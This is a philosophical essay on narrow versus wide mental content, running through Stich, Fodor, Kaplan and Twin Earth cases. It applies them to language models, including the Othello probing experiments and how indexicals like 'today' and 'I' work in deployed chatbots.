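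In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (first published in 1991), Stich (2011) distinguishes two ways of sorting such states into types. By the "skinny" standard, two states are of the same type if they interact with other inner states in the same way. By the "fat" standard, which he prefers, they must also have the same connections to stimuli and behaviour. Exact duplicates have the same syntax by either standard.

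Stich argues that fat syntax differs from narrow content, though Fodor might have welcomed equating them. Suppose a trusted friend tells both Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, and a sighted person that there is a fat cat in the room. Both now believe it, so Stich counts their beliefs as having the same narrow content. But seeing a cat would produce this belief only in the sighted person, so the two states differ in fat syntax. If mental processes depend on syntax alone, many of the accurate generalisations about them will concern states classified by fat syntax, which draws finer distinctions than narrow content. Stich adds that our judgments about whether somebody has a given belief shift with context, so categories based on those judgments are too unstable for science.

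Coarse categories are still useful, though. Keller and the sighted person might both ask whose cat it is, and a theory with only fine categories will miss what they have in common. Egan similarly argues that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer the classification that covers more cases. She also disagrees with Stich, who thinks that sensitivity to context makes content useless to science. She thinks it helps content connect a formal theory with the surroundings in which a creature lives.

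Stich limited his proposal to minds that work like conventional computers, and noted that it would not fit easily with connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. For a trained network, then, the alternative to explaining behaviour by content is to describe only causal roles, meaning which inputs raise an activation and how that activation affects later activations and the output.

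### A network that plays Othello

An experimenter can change one of a network's inner states, leave everything else alone and see what the network does next, which is not possible with Oscar. A well-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Players turn over a line of their opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc.

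Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) as a case study. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of Othello moves, such as F5 D6 C3 D3, with no rules or picture of the board. The trained model gave high probability to legal moves, and Othello has far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them all.

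To find out how the model did this, the researchers trained probes, small separate programs that guess a fact from the model's activations alone. Each probe guessed whether a square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

That result alone does not show that the model uses the board. The activations might only record the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from them. So the researchers edited the activations that the probes relied on, as if a square had changed from one colour to the other, and let the model continue computing. Its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for boards that no legal series of moves can produce.

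Researchers call this kind of intervention activation patching, and it can also be applied to ordinary language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If an experimenter changes the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced whole chains of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, the same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handled only the final translation.

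Later work on Othello complicates this picture. Lin and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network's success comes partly from many rules of thumb working alongside its model of the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested networks with measures inspired by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages in which sequences are grouped together if they have the same legal continuations. In Othello, two orders of play can lead to the same position with the same player to move, and a network that tracks the board should treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues found that networks which do well on existing tests can differ in how coherent their internal models are.

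This resembles Stich's complaint about coarse categories. "The model works out legal moves from the board" is a useful generalisation that usually holds, but predicting the model's mistakes also requires knowing the rules of thumb.

### Black on e4, or something less?

If an edit succeeds, the researchers say that they changed the model's representation of e4 from black to white. But the lists of moves don't include colours. Suppose that on another planet Othello is played with the colours reversed, so that white moves first and the four starting discs have the opposite colours. The games played there could produce the same lists of moves, and a network trained on them in the same way would have the same weights. Researchers there would apply the label "white on e4" to the state that we label "black on e4", and both groups' edits would have the effects they predicted. We can't determine by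 patching which label is right, because the difference between them lies outside the network.

The other game could involve 64 lamps that are off, red or green and that change according to the same rules. Egan discusses a similar case, adapted from Martin Davies. One component of a creature's visual system computes depth from the differences between the images in its two eyes. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon exchanged the two components, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that they are the same mechanism, and that whether its states represent depth or sound depends on the system around it. By the same reasoning, the Othello network and the lamp network are the same mechanism, and "black on e4" describes only the Othello network.

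Both networks still fit a more abstract description, in which 64 places are each empty or in one of two conditions and rules determine how the conditions change. This description is enough to predict the effects of the edits, and an accidental copy would fit it too, so it is the best candidate here for the explanatory narrow content that Fodor was looking for.

The links to tokens have to be part of it, however. Rotating an Othello board by half a turn leaves the starting position looking the same but swaps f5 and c4. In a network that had learned the rules perfectly, the states for f5 and c4 would therefore be related to the other states in matching ways. They would differ in that one responds to the token for F5 and the other to the token for C4. The two states would be of the same type by Stich's skinny standard, and only the fat standard would separate them.

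Stich could accept all of this and still say that it describes causal roles, not content. The abstract description does have an advantage over a list of what each activation does in every position. The list would be impossibly long, while a description using the 64 places and the rules predicts the effects of edits that nobody has tried. That shows that the description is good, but a good description of a clock's gears, which represent nothing, also predicts what will happen if someone moves one of them.

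Content requires more than this, because a state with content can be wrong. When researchers edit the state for e4, the model's activations no longer fit the moves it has processed, and it is natural to say that the model now misrepresents the board. Both sides of this mismatch are inside the running model, so any duplicate in the same state would share it.

But a mismatch exists only relative to a set of rules. Suppose one of the model's rules of thumb leads it to predict an illegal move. Either it has made a mistake about Othello, or it is correctly following the rules of a slightly different game. We can count the trained model's prediction as a mistake because of the games in its training data. An accidental copy has no training data, so nothing in its history makes the same prediction a mistake.

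## Is narrow content a function from contexts to truth conditions?

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor held that a thinker's surroundings settle what a thought is about, and proposed that narrow content is the way the thought's truth conditions depend on those surroundings. Oscar's "water" thoughts are about H2O if he grew up on Earth and about XYZ if he grew up on Twin Earth, and the same is true of his twin's thoughts.

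This pattern is a function because it pairs each context with one wide content. A context includes everything in a thinker's history and surroundings that affects what the thinker's thoughts are about. Voltolini (1997), in *Is Narrow Content the Same As Content of Narrow State Types Opaquely Taxonomized?*, notes that the proposal echoes David Kaplan's earlier theory of words such as "I" and "now". These words are simpler than "water", and they show what kind of function Fodor had in mind.

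### The rule for "I"

If Ann says "I was insulted yesterday" on Monday and Bob says the same words on Tuesday, they make different claims, and one claim may be true while the other is false. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1989) calls the claim the content of the sentence in that context, and the rule that determines it from the context the sentence's character. The character of "I" is the rule that the word refers to whoever is speaking or writing, and Ann and Bob both follow it. Character is therefore a function from contexts to contents, and a content is a function from circumstances (ways things are or might have been) to truth values.

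One situation can serve as both a context and a circumstance, so the two are easy to confuse. Kaplan separates them with the sentence "I wish I were not speaking now". The context supplies a person and a moment, and the speaker wishes for circumstances in which that person is silent at that moment. Nobody has to be speaking in those circumstances. Another of Kaplan's examples, "I am here now", is true whenever someone utters it, but it isn't a necessary truth, because he could have been working in his garden instead of presenting his paper in Portland.

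One consequence, which Kaplan takes from Gottlob Frege, is that repeating a claim in a new context can require new words. A speaker who said something yesterday using "today" must use "yesterday" to say the same thing today. Another is that a person can know the rule without knowing the context. Kaplan remarks that he might use "here" on two occasions and not recognise that the place is the same.

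### From "I" to "water"

Kaplan held that most words, unlike "I", have no indexical element, meaning no dependence on who is speaking, when or where, and that such words have the same content in every context. If Oscar visits Twin Earth for an afternoon, his "here" refers to a place on Twin Earth, but his "water" still refers to H2O because he acquired the concept on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he would probably misidentify a lake of XYZ as water.

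Stephen White (1982) therefore gave thoughts two contexts, a context of acquisition a and a context of use u. His function P maps a to another function, P(a), which maps u to a wide content, P(a)(u). When someone on a Twin Earth beach thinks "there is water here", the wide content depends on a. If a is Earth, the content is that there is H2O on that beach, which is false. If a is Twin Earth, the content is that there is XYZ on that beach, which is true. On an Earth beach the truth values would be reversed.

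Fodor used a single context for both purposes. If that context includes the thinker's history as well as the present surroundings, his function N is N(c) = P(c)(c), which is White's function P given the same context twice.

Fodor, as quoted by Stich, says it would be a miracle if duplicates did not share this function. Fodor's brain and his twin's are alike, so if Fodor were in his twin's context, his "water" thoughts would be about XYZ if and only if his twin's are. This seems right, but the argument relies only on the twins being alike, so we learn very little from it about what they share.

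### What the function leaves out

We can't report the thought that Oscar and his twin share by saying that both think that water is wet, because the twin has no thoughts about water. Any other English word with wide content would fail for the same reason. Fodor conceded that narrow content is "radically inexpressible", but suggested that we can "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence, such as "Water is wet", without using it. People already do this with "I". If Ann says "Otto said that I am a fool", "I" refers to Ann. To report that Otto used the words "I am a fool" about himself, she has to quote him. Kaplan claims that quotation is the only way in English to interpret an indexical relative to a different context.

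Stich thinks Fodor gave up too much here. He proposes putting square brackets around an ordinary sentence and stipulating that "believes that [water is wet]" applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their exact duplicates. The notation has some odd results. In Stich's version of Putnam's example with the pans, each twin's belief about what pots are usually made of has two bracketed contents, one for aluminium and one for molybdenum, but Stich finds this harmless.

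A bigger problem is that the notation gives the same narrow content to everyone who believes that water is wet, including Oscar and an expert chemist. The chemist's thoughts explicitly concern H2O, so a duplicate of him on Twin Earth would also be thinking about H2O, and would be wrong about what fills the lakes there. The function for the chemist's belief therefore differs from the function for Oscar's. Kenneth Taylor made a similar point to Stich about Helen Keller's belief that there is a fat cat in the room, which might differ in wide content from a sighted person's belief in some contexts. Stich replied that he wasn't at all clear what a context is. The bracket notation is easy to write down, but it groups together thinkers whom the functions would distinguish, and nobody can say exactly what those functions are.

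The function also has no truth conditions of its own. If Oscar and his twin each think "Lake Superior is full of water", and the lake is full of XYZ, the twin's thought is true and Oscar's is false. They share the function, so it alone can't determine whether either thought is true. Someone who believes that content must have truth conditions will conclude that the function isn't content.

Finally, almost any function from contexts to truth conditions seems to qualify as a narrow content. For example, one such function pairs Earth with the content that H2O is wet and Twin Earth with the content that Paris is in France, but no one could have a thought that behaved like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that only functions a mind could somehow carry out are of interest, and that how the mind does so may matter more than the function itself.

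Suppose two spies agree that a pebble on a windowsill means the meeting is off, and two others agree that it means the meeting is on. We can then write down a function from contexts to contents for the pebble, and every exact duplicate of the pebble shares it. But hardly anyone would say that the pebble has narrow content. For Oscar's thought to have narrow content, something about how Oscar works must explain why the thought's function takes the values it does.

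### The diagonal

We can get truth conditions from the function. Oscar is looking at a beaker of colourless liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". The table covers three contexts, which differ in the liquid from which he acquired his concept and in what the beaker holds. Each row gives the wide content of his thought in one context, by showing whether that content is true in the world of each of the three.

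| Oscar's context | World where the beaker holds XYZ | World where the beaker holds H2O | World where the beaker holds sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept from XYZ, beaker of XYZ | True | False | False |
| Concept from H2O, beaker of H2O | False | True | False |
| Concept from H2O, beaker of sulphuric acid | False | True | False |

The last two rows are the same because the concept came from H2O in both, so the thought in both is that the beaker holds H2O. Oscar, who knows no chemistry, cannot tell which row is his, but he does not need to if we read only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the values are true, true, false. Each cell on the diagonal gives the thought's truth value for one context in the world of that context. Together these cells give the diagonal proposition, whose value for a context c is the truth value of N(c) in the world of c.

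Roughly, the diagonal proposition is true when the beaker holds the stuff from which Oscar got his concept. It therefore differs from "there is a clear, drinkable liquid in the beaker". In a fourth context, for example, Oscar acquired his concept from XYZ but the beaker holds H2O. His thought is then that the beaker holds XYZ, which is false, although the liquid is clear and drinkable.

"I am here now" works the same way. It is true everywhere on the diagonal, because a thinker is always wherever she is when she thinks it, but each row contains false cells, because she might have been somewhere else. Each row represents what she claims in one context, and the diagonal represents what she can be sure of without knowing which context she is in.

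Robert Stalnaker introduced the diagonal proposition for another purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone has proposed it as an account of narrow content, though Stalnaker read Loar as doing so and some philosophers have read Chalmers' early work the same way. Chalmers pointed out an awkward consequence of such an account. Every context on the diagonal contains the thought, because otherwise there would be nothing to evaluate. The thought that someone is thinking therefore has no truth value in a world without thinkers, where it ought to be false. Similarly, if a language model outputs "there are no neural networks", that sentence is false in every context on its diagonal because a network produced it, even though the sentence is about networks in general and does not mention its own origin. Chalmers avoids this by using scenarios, which need not contain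 the thinker.

### What has to stay the same?

To fill in the diagonal we put Oscar's thought into different contexts, so we need to know what makes something in another context the same thought. Ned Block and Stalnaker (1999) argued that all the likely answers give wrong results. Suppose Oscar's belief that water is wet is something like a sentence in his brain, which we can recognise by its form whatever it means. In some possible brain, a sentence of that form means that dogs have fur. If the same form is enough to make it the same thought, the narrow content of Oscar's belief would be true in a world with no watery liquid, where dogs are furry and somebody has this sentence with that meaning, which is absurd.

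If we instead hold the wide content constant, we include only contexts in which the sentence means that water is wet. This excludes the twin's context, where the sentence means something else, so the account no longer covers the case Fodor designed it for. If we hold the narrow content constant, we include the right contexts, but we have to know the narrow content before we can work out what it is.

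For a language model, we can say more exactly what to hold constant across contexts. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A different network with lists of the same length could have exactly the numbers that this model has while processing "dogs have fur", so holding the list constant is not enough. We could instead require each context to contain a computational duplicate of the model that has processed the same tokens. This rules out nearly every other context, because training on different text would almost always have produced different weights.

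It also rules out too much. Modern training text includes the chemical composition of water, so for a present-day model the only XYZ worlds left are odd ones in which the chemists were all mistaken or lying. To include ordinary XYZ worlds, we would have to accept networks that are merely similar to ours. We would then need to say which similarities matter, and the obvious candidate, similarity in what the states mean, makes the account circular again.

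### The contexts of a language model

A language model's weights and code determine a function from tokens to activations and next-token probabilities, but that function's inputs and outputs are only numbers. Defining a function from contexts to contents also requires facts about the world that never enter the network, and a theory of reference that relates those facts to the model's words.

Different theories of reference give different functions for the same weights. If reference depends on the history of words, as Mandelkern and Linzen hold, the model's "water" refers to whatever the writers of its training text were writing about. If reference depends on the intentions of the people using the model, the word refers to whatever they mean. A defender of the mapping account can correctly reply that the true theory is the same in every context, so exact duplicates still share a function and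 the content stays narrow. But studying the weights alone would not reveal which function it is.

For a deployed model, "the context" covers at least five things, including the system prompt (the instructions a company places before the conversation).

| Part of the context | What it may help to settle | Does it reach the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Training origin | What "water" refers to | Only through its effect on the weights |
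| System prompt | Which character "I" stands for | Yes, as tokens |
| Date of use | Which day "today" is | Only if some text states it |
| Retrieved documents | What "this report" refers to | Yes, as tokens |
| User | Who "you" is, and which country "the president" leads | Only through what the user types |

Training origin is White's context of acquisition, and the other four belong to the context of use. But the system prompt and the retrieved documents also become part of the model's present state, so changing either one produces a different state, with its own function from contexts to truth conditions, rather than putting the same state into a new context.

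The origin of a text can vary while the model's state stays the same. Suppose a system prompt describes the model as Ada, an assistant at Harbour Bank. A bank might have written it, or a student at home might have made up the bank and typed the same tokens. The activations would match, but only in the first case could "our opening hours" refer to the hours of an actual bank.

A model's training origin and its use can also support different referents for the same word. Suppose engineers take a model trained on Earth to Twin Earth, where a user asks it "Is there water in this lake?" and it outputs "Yes". The weights derive from text about H2O, but the user's word refers to XYZ. White's notation represents both facts in P(Earth)(this conversation), the content we want, but doesn't determine what that content is. If the model is like Oscar on his afternoon visit, its reply is false. But the reply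 answers a question about XYZ, and the user would be right to rely on it. It seems more reasonable in this case to interpret the reply using the user's meaning, which makes a model's "water" a little more like "here".

A person's words may change reference too, but slowly. On Burge's view, if Oscar stayed on Twin Earth, his "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing. A model with fixed weights does not change gradually in this way. Its words either take on the users' reference in each conversation or keep their old reference until someone retrains the model.

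### "Now", "the current president" and "I"

Twin Earth is imaginary, but two runs of a model at different times can be real duplicates. Suppose an engineer gave a model the prompt "Who is the current president of the United States?", with no date, on 19 January 2025 and again on 21 January. She controlled the software and hardware so that the weights, tokens and activations matched to the last bit, and both runs gave the same reply, say "Joe Biden". The reply was true the first time and false the second, because Donald Trump took office on 20 January.

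This is the best case for the mapping account. The two runs share a function that pairs each day with the claim that Biden is president on that day, and they differ only in the day. The account explains why one reply is true and the other false, and the function is easy to state.

Duplicates can differ in place as well as in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two duplicates in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", though one of them is in room 251. Two copies of a model in different data centres could both output "I am running in Oregon". A context must therefore specify an agent and a time as well as a world.

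If the engineer puts the correct date in the system prompt, the two runs are no longer duplicates. A model whose training text covered the 2024 election could then work out the right answer on each day. The prompt adds a fact about the context to the model's state, much as a chemistry lesson would add one to Oscar's.

The date in the system prompt can also be wrong. Suppose the prompt gives the date as Tuesday 3 March 2026, but it is Thursday 5 March, and the model outputs "Today is Tuesday". Under Kaplan's rule, "today" refers to the day of use, so the sentence is false. That seems right, since a user who missed an appointment because of it would have good reason to complain.

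In other cases, it is less clear which time a word like "current" refers to. A historian might run the model that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained on text up to 1913 to get an impression of that period. If it outputs "The current president is Woodrow Wilson", she will take "current" to mean 1913, when Wilson took office, and count the sentence as true. The same sentence from a customer-service chatbot would be false. People face a similar choice with recordings. When an answering machine plays "I am not here now", callers take "now" to be the time of their call, not the time of the recording. So applying the rule for "now" requires a further decision about which moment counts, and the model's weights don't determine that moment.

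A retrieved document may have a different date from the model's reply. If a model copies "the president spoke today" from a news article dated 19 January 2025 into a reply two days later, the reply makes a different claim from the article. To make the same claim, it has to use different words, such as "Joe Biden spoke on 19 January", as Frege's point about "today" and "yesterday" implies.

A model can lack the date and still have the rule for "today", just as Kaplan could know the rule for "here" without recognising the place. A researcher could test for this by moving the date in the prompt forward by one day and checking whether the model changes "today" to "yesterday" for the same event. A network that did this reliably would carry out part of Kaplan's function, taking a stated date as input and giving the appropriate word as output. This helps answer the objection that any function would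 qualify, because something inside the network makes one function the right one.

The corresponding test for "water" would state in the prompt that the lakes have turned out to hold XYZ and check whether the model then treats XYZ as water. This may show something about how the model handles the concept, but it does not change the model's context of acquisition, because a model trained on Earth still got the word from people who wrote about H2O. Nothing in the network takes the real training origin as an input and produces a subject matter. The mapping account's function for "water" only records what a theory of reference would imply about the same weights given different training histories.

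"I" is harder to interpret than "now", because it isn't obvious who or what the speaker is. According to Kaplan, "I" refers to the agent of the context, meaning the speaker or writer of that occurrence. With a language model, several things could be that agent. "I have seven billion weights" could be true of a file that thousands of computers are running at once. "I answered that a minute ago" fits a single conversation, and "My name is Ada" fits the character in the system prompt, but no single candidate makes all three sentences true.

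In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy doubt that any candidate qualifies as the speaker. They argue that words such as "I", "here" and "now" require a speaker who is situated in physical and social space and intends to refer to something. In their view, language models cannot form such intentions, and neither a model nor the characters it plays seem to occupy the right sort of space. They conclude that accounts of reference like Mandelkern and Linzen's cover only a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names and words for natural kinds. Even so, they consider counting the characters, rather than the models, as members of our linguistic communities.

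Their argument is stronger for "I" and "here" than for "now". Successive replies in one conversation may come from machines in different cities, so people seldom want to know where the hardware is. When people say "here", the place always includes the speaker's exact location, but how far it extends varies from one use to the next, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of indexicals. Every reply, however, occurs at some time. Readers of the two replies about the president would call one true and the other false by their dates, without first asking whether the model intended anything.

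### A copy with no context of acquisition

An accidental copy of the Earth model has no context of acquisition, so the function has no value for it and its "water" has no wide content. But the copy still shares a function with the Earth model, since any network with those weights would have been about H2O given Earth's history. Anyone who identifies narrow content with the function must therefore accept that a state can have narrow content without being true or false of anything.

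On White's account, the context of use can't fill the gap. The copy runs on a real machine on a particular day, but its "today" doesn't refer to that day, just as its "water" doesn't refer to water. The context of acquisition supplies the rule that we then apply to the context of use. For Kaplan too, linguistic conventions set a word's character, and "today" refers to the day of use because English speakers use it that way. The copy performs the same computations as the trained model, so it would pass the test with the shifted date. But it didn't get its words from English speakers, so there is no rule to apply to the date.

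One could add a rule that a network acquires its words when people start using it. The copy's "water" would then refer to H2O if English speakers on Earth chatted with it, and to XYZ if people on Twin Earth did. But by the same rule, readers could give meaning to anything that looks like writing. Mandelkern and Linzen describe ants whose trail happens to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano. They think the ants have said nothing, whoever reads the trail.

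Baggio and Murphy extend this example to a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They call it "fairly obvious" whether such a model would have any philosophical import, however fluent it was, and they evidently mean that it would not. The ant-trained model does have a context of acquisition, but nobody in that context was referring to anything. If reference follows the history of words, the function therefore gives the result that the model's words refer to nothing. For the accidental copy, the function gives no result unless a theorist adds a rule for networks without a history. If the trails happened to match the Earth model's training text exactly, the ant-trained model could have the same weights as the other two. All three networks would then share a function, but only the Earth model's "water" would refer to H2O.

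## Why did Fodor abandon narrow content, and do his reasons hold for language models?

Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a function from contexts to truth conditions. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he argued that psychologists could probably do without it, because wide content could explain behaviour by itself provided that a few awkward cases turned out to be impossible, misdescribed or rare.

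According to Lee's (1995) review of the book, Fodor was trying to fit three views together. The first is that psychologists explain what people do by what their thoughts are about. The second is that what a thought is about depends on information, meaning a reliable link between a state in the head and something in the world. The third is that thinking is computation over inner symbols, and that this computation depends only on the symbols' form, as in the programs Stich took as his model. Fodor held that these symbols are structured much like sentences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*.

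The difficulty is that a symbol's form is inside the head but its link to the world is not. In Fodor's words, it is "as though one's having ears should somehow guarantee that one has siblings" (quoted in Brook and Stainton 1997, *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*).

Fodor replied that psychological laws can rely on a link between form and content that isn't guaranteed, as long as it nearly always holds in our world and in worlds with the same laws of nature. Exceptions do no harm if they are rare and, above all, unsystematic. In the same way, looks alone can't make paper into money, but paper that looks like a dollar bill nearly always is one, because the police arrest counterfeiters.

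### Twins and experts

Oscar and his twin have the same inner symbols but think about different liquids. Fodor replied that such pairs couldn't occur under our laws of nature. This is plausible if XYZ, the twin's liquid, has to behave exactly like water. How a liquid boils, freezes and dissolves salt depends on its molecules, so a liquid made of different molecules would seem to need different physics to do all of this identically.

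But the example doesn't require a perfect match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Oscar and his twin need only have missed the differences. Other examples use real substances, such as the metals aluminium and molybdenum, whose names two communities could easily have swapped.

Fodor had a separate answer for cases that depend on experts. Putnam concluded from his elm and beech example that botanists help to fix what his word "elm" means. Fodor thought this confused meaning with a way of finding things out. As Lee explains, Fodor compared consulting an expert to doing an experiment. Someone who wants to know whether a tree is an elm can test its leaves in a laboratory or ask a botanist. Either way, she puts herself in a situation where she will come to believe that it is an elm only if it is one, and the botanist contributes no more to the meaning of "elm" than the laboratory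 equipment does.

This explains how one person's "elm" and "beech" can differ in content even though she pictures both trees the same way. She has two symbols, and with a botanist's help she would apply them to different trees. The explanation works less well for the pan buyers, who would get different answers from their local metallurgists but would still be duplicates before they asked. Fodor has to say that such pairs are too rare to matter, which is true of people but is a weaker claim than saying they are impossible.

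Brook and Stainton found a further complication in Fodor's distinction between two versions of the view that content is information. On the causal version, a symbol's content depends on what has actually caused it to occur. On the version Fodor preferred, it depends on what would cause it to occur, so a person's "dog" can mean dog even if no dog has ever prompted her to use it. The first thoughts of Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary double who forms by chance in a swamp, have content on Fodor's preferred version but not on the causal one.

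That version also removes the difference between the twins. Oscar would say "water" if someone handed him a glass of XYZ, and his twin would say it if someone handed him H2O. Brook and Stainton argue that a disposition that makes no difference to what anyone does, or would do, is not a disposition at all, so one can't restore the difference by insisting that Oscar's disposition is really directed at H2O and his twin's at XYZ. They conclude that Twin Earth isn't even an apparent problem for this version. But if the twins share a content because they have the same dispositions, then every exact duplicate under the same laws of nature would share it too, which makes it narrow. On this reading, Fodor kept a kind of narrow content without calling it that.

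### Oedipus and Pierre

A thinker can also have two representations of one thing and not treat them as the same. Such cases are called Frege cases, after Gottlob Frege, who asked how "the morning star is the evening star" could be informative when both names refer to Venus.

Oedipus is the standard example. He wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, but he married Jocasta, who was his mother. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, compare his story with the ordinary psychological law that if someone wants something and believes she can bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will try. If only wide content counts, wanting not to marry his mother was the same as wanting not to marry Jocasta. Oedipus therefore met the law's conditions but did the opposite of what it predicts.

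In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie", meaning that London is pretty. He later moves to England, learns English from the people around him without translating, and settles in a part of London he dislikes. He now also accepts "London is not pretty", without realizing that Londres and London are the same city. His two beliefs contradict each other in wide content, but he couldn't discover this by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a natural response, though not Kripke's own, is to say that the beliefs differ in narrow content.

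Fodor's response was that people like Oedipus are exceptions to the laws, in the way that a feather in the wind is an exception to a simple law of falling. "What happened to Oedipus was exceptional enough to write a play about", as Lee quotes him. To support this he proposed a principle of informational equilibrium: normally, a person who learned all the relevant facts would still act as she did. He argued for it from three claims:

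1. You cannot choose one thing over another unless you believe you would still prefer it if you knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

Suppose a commuter takes the train because she believes it is faster than the bus. By the first claim, she also believes that no further fact would change her mind. If she arrives early and this is no accident, her beliefs must be true, including the belief that no further fact would change her mind. Since rational actions normally succeed, people must normally be right about this, but Oedipus was not.

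Aydede and Robbins think that this argument fails because the word "normally" shifts its meaning. If it means "usually", the principle is probably true, but it doesn't make Oedipus an exception. He nearly always knew who people were when he acted, and an unusual case can still fall under a law. We expect exceptions to involve some kind of breakdown, and there was nothing wrong with how Oedipus reasoned.

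If "normally" means that any properly functioning agent must be in equilibrium, the principle would exclude him, but it no longer follows from the three claims, because the third claim is only that rational actions tend to succeed. A psychology that covered only successful actions would leave out much of what people do.

They also reject the first claim. Suppose a shopper with a dangerous mint allergy has to choose quickly between an orange sweet and a green one. She is sure that the orange sweet contains no mint but does contain cholesterol, which she would rather avoid. She thinks the green one has a 10% chance of containing mint and an independent 10% chance of containing cholesterol. That leaves an 81% chance that it contains neither, so she believes she would probably choose it if she knew all the facts. She still takes the orange one, which is rational because mint could kill her.

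A simpler explanation of why rational actions generally succeed is that people usually base their beliefs on evidence, and such beliefs are usually true. Aydede and Robbins, who credit Arjo (1996) with roughly the same point, add that psychologists need not build this success into their laws. A psychology with finer contents could explain both successful actions and Oedipus's marriage, which gives it an advantage over Fodor's if other things are equal. Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor never said what keeps people from having Frege cases all the time, though he promised something like the police in the dollar example. They suggest natural selection.

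These objections undermine the claim that any psychology must set Frege cases aside. They don't show that such cases are common, and Fodor officially claimed only that psychological laws may well be wide for all we know. So his position depends on how often people or machines fail to connect two representations of the same thing, and whether those failures are systematic.

### The symbol itself

Fodor explained these rare cases by saying that a mode of presentation, the way a thing is given to a thinker, is just the symbol she uses for it. *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* (Rupert 2008) illustrates this with Mary, who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but has never learned that his real name was Samuel Clemens. On Fodor's view, the belief that Twain wrote the book and the belief that Clemens did have the same content. But Mary can have one belief without the other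 because they involve different inner symbols, and only one of them leads her to nod when someone mentions Twain.

In *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), Fodor applied this answer to another of Kripke's puzzles. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter assumes they are different people because he doubts that politicians have any musical talent. He seems to believe both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski did not. A difference between names can't explain this, since there is only one name. Fodor's solution was that Peter has two mental symbols, which both happen to be spelled "Paderewski" in English.

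Critics disagree about how well this works. The review of *LOT 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts the computational approach to Frege's problem among the book's strengths, but *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of what Fodor says about the problem in the book is mistaken. The proposal does let him handle Mary's case without narrow content. Exact duplicates have the same symbols, so the difference between her two beliefs is internal, but the beliefs differ in form and not in what they represent.

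Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, objects that people could not share modes of presentation of this kind, although Fodor himself required that people be able to share concepts. Rupert describes an example of Aydede's in which Superman is real and a villain attacks a crowd while Clark Kent stands nearby in his glasses. Some people beg him for help, and the others run. The runners apparently behave alike because they all think of him as Clark Kent. If that means they have the same symbol, we need a way to tell when a symbol in one head is the same as a symbol in another. We can't use the symbol's role in thinking, because everyone's memories and beliefs are different, or the neurons that carry it, because no two brains have the same wiring.

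Schneider's *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases* defends "Broad Psychology", Fodor's term for the view that psychologists need only wide content to classify mental states. Rupert quotes a principle of hers that doesn't mention shared symbols. Roughly, if a system has two representations of one thing, hasn't linked them, and needs the link to succeed, it will appear to act irrationally. Each runner has two unlinked symbols for the man in glasses, and they don't have to be the same two in every runner.

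Rupert adds that the runners' active symbols have similar connections to other states. Seeing the glasses activates the symbol, and the symbol activates beliefs about shyness and weakness. Theorists can identify those other states by their wide content, so the runners can have something in common after all. He thinks we mistake these connections for content because we learn most concepts by learning what to infer with them.

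### Identical models in different places

Fodor claimed that pairs of thinkers in exactly the same inner state don't occur. Among people, such pairs exist only in philosophers' thought experiments, but companies run many identical copies of a language model at once, so his claim is false of models. This matters only if the copies' surroundings differ in a way that changes content.

A word like "water" usually has the same wide content in every copy of a model, because all the copies come from one training run. Other expressions may differ in content between copies. Suppose two shops use the same assistant with the same instructions, and a customer in each types "Please tell the manager that the freezer is leaking." The two copies compute the same thing, but the message goes to a different manager in each shop. Wide laws can handle this case, because the law about wanting and trying applies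 to both copies, although each is trying to tell a different person. That law doesn't explain why the copies use the same words, but their identical weights and prompts do.

Twin models, which have the same weights but different origins, are a harder case. Engineers could make a pair on Earth with artificial text. Suppose that in one town the baker is called Ann and the judge is called Beth, and in another the baker is Beth and the judge is Ann. The short official records of their lives are otherwise the same. To protect privacy, a clerk in the second town swaps the two names throughout its records, which then match the first town's word for word. An engineer trains a small network on each set of records with the same chips, code and random seeds, and gets identical weights. If reference follows the history of words, "Ann" refers to the baker called Ann in the first network and to the baker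 whose real name is Beth in the second.

The laws of nature allow such pairs, so Fodor's stronger reason fails for networks. His weaker one still holds for now, because nobody has a practical reason to build these pairs and the models people use don't come from them.

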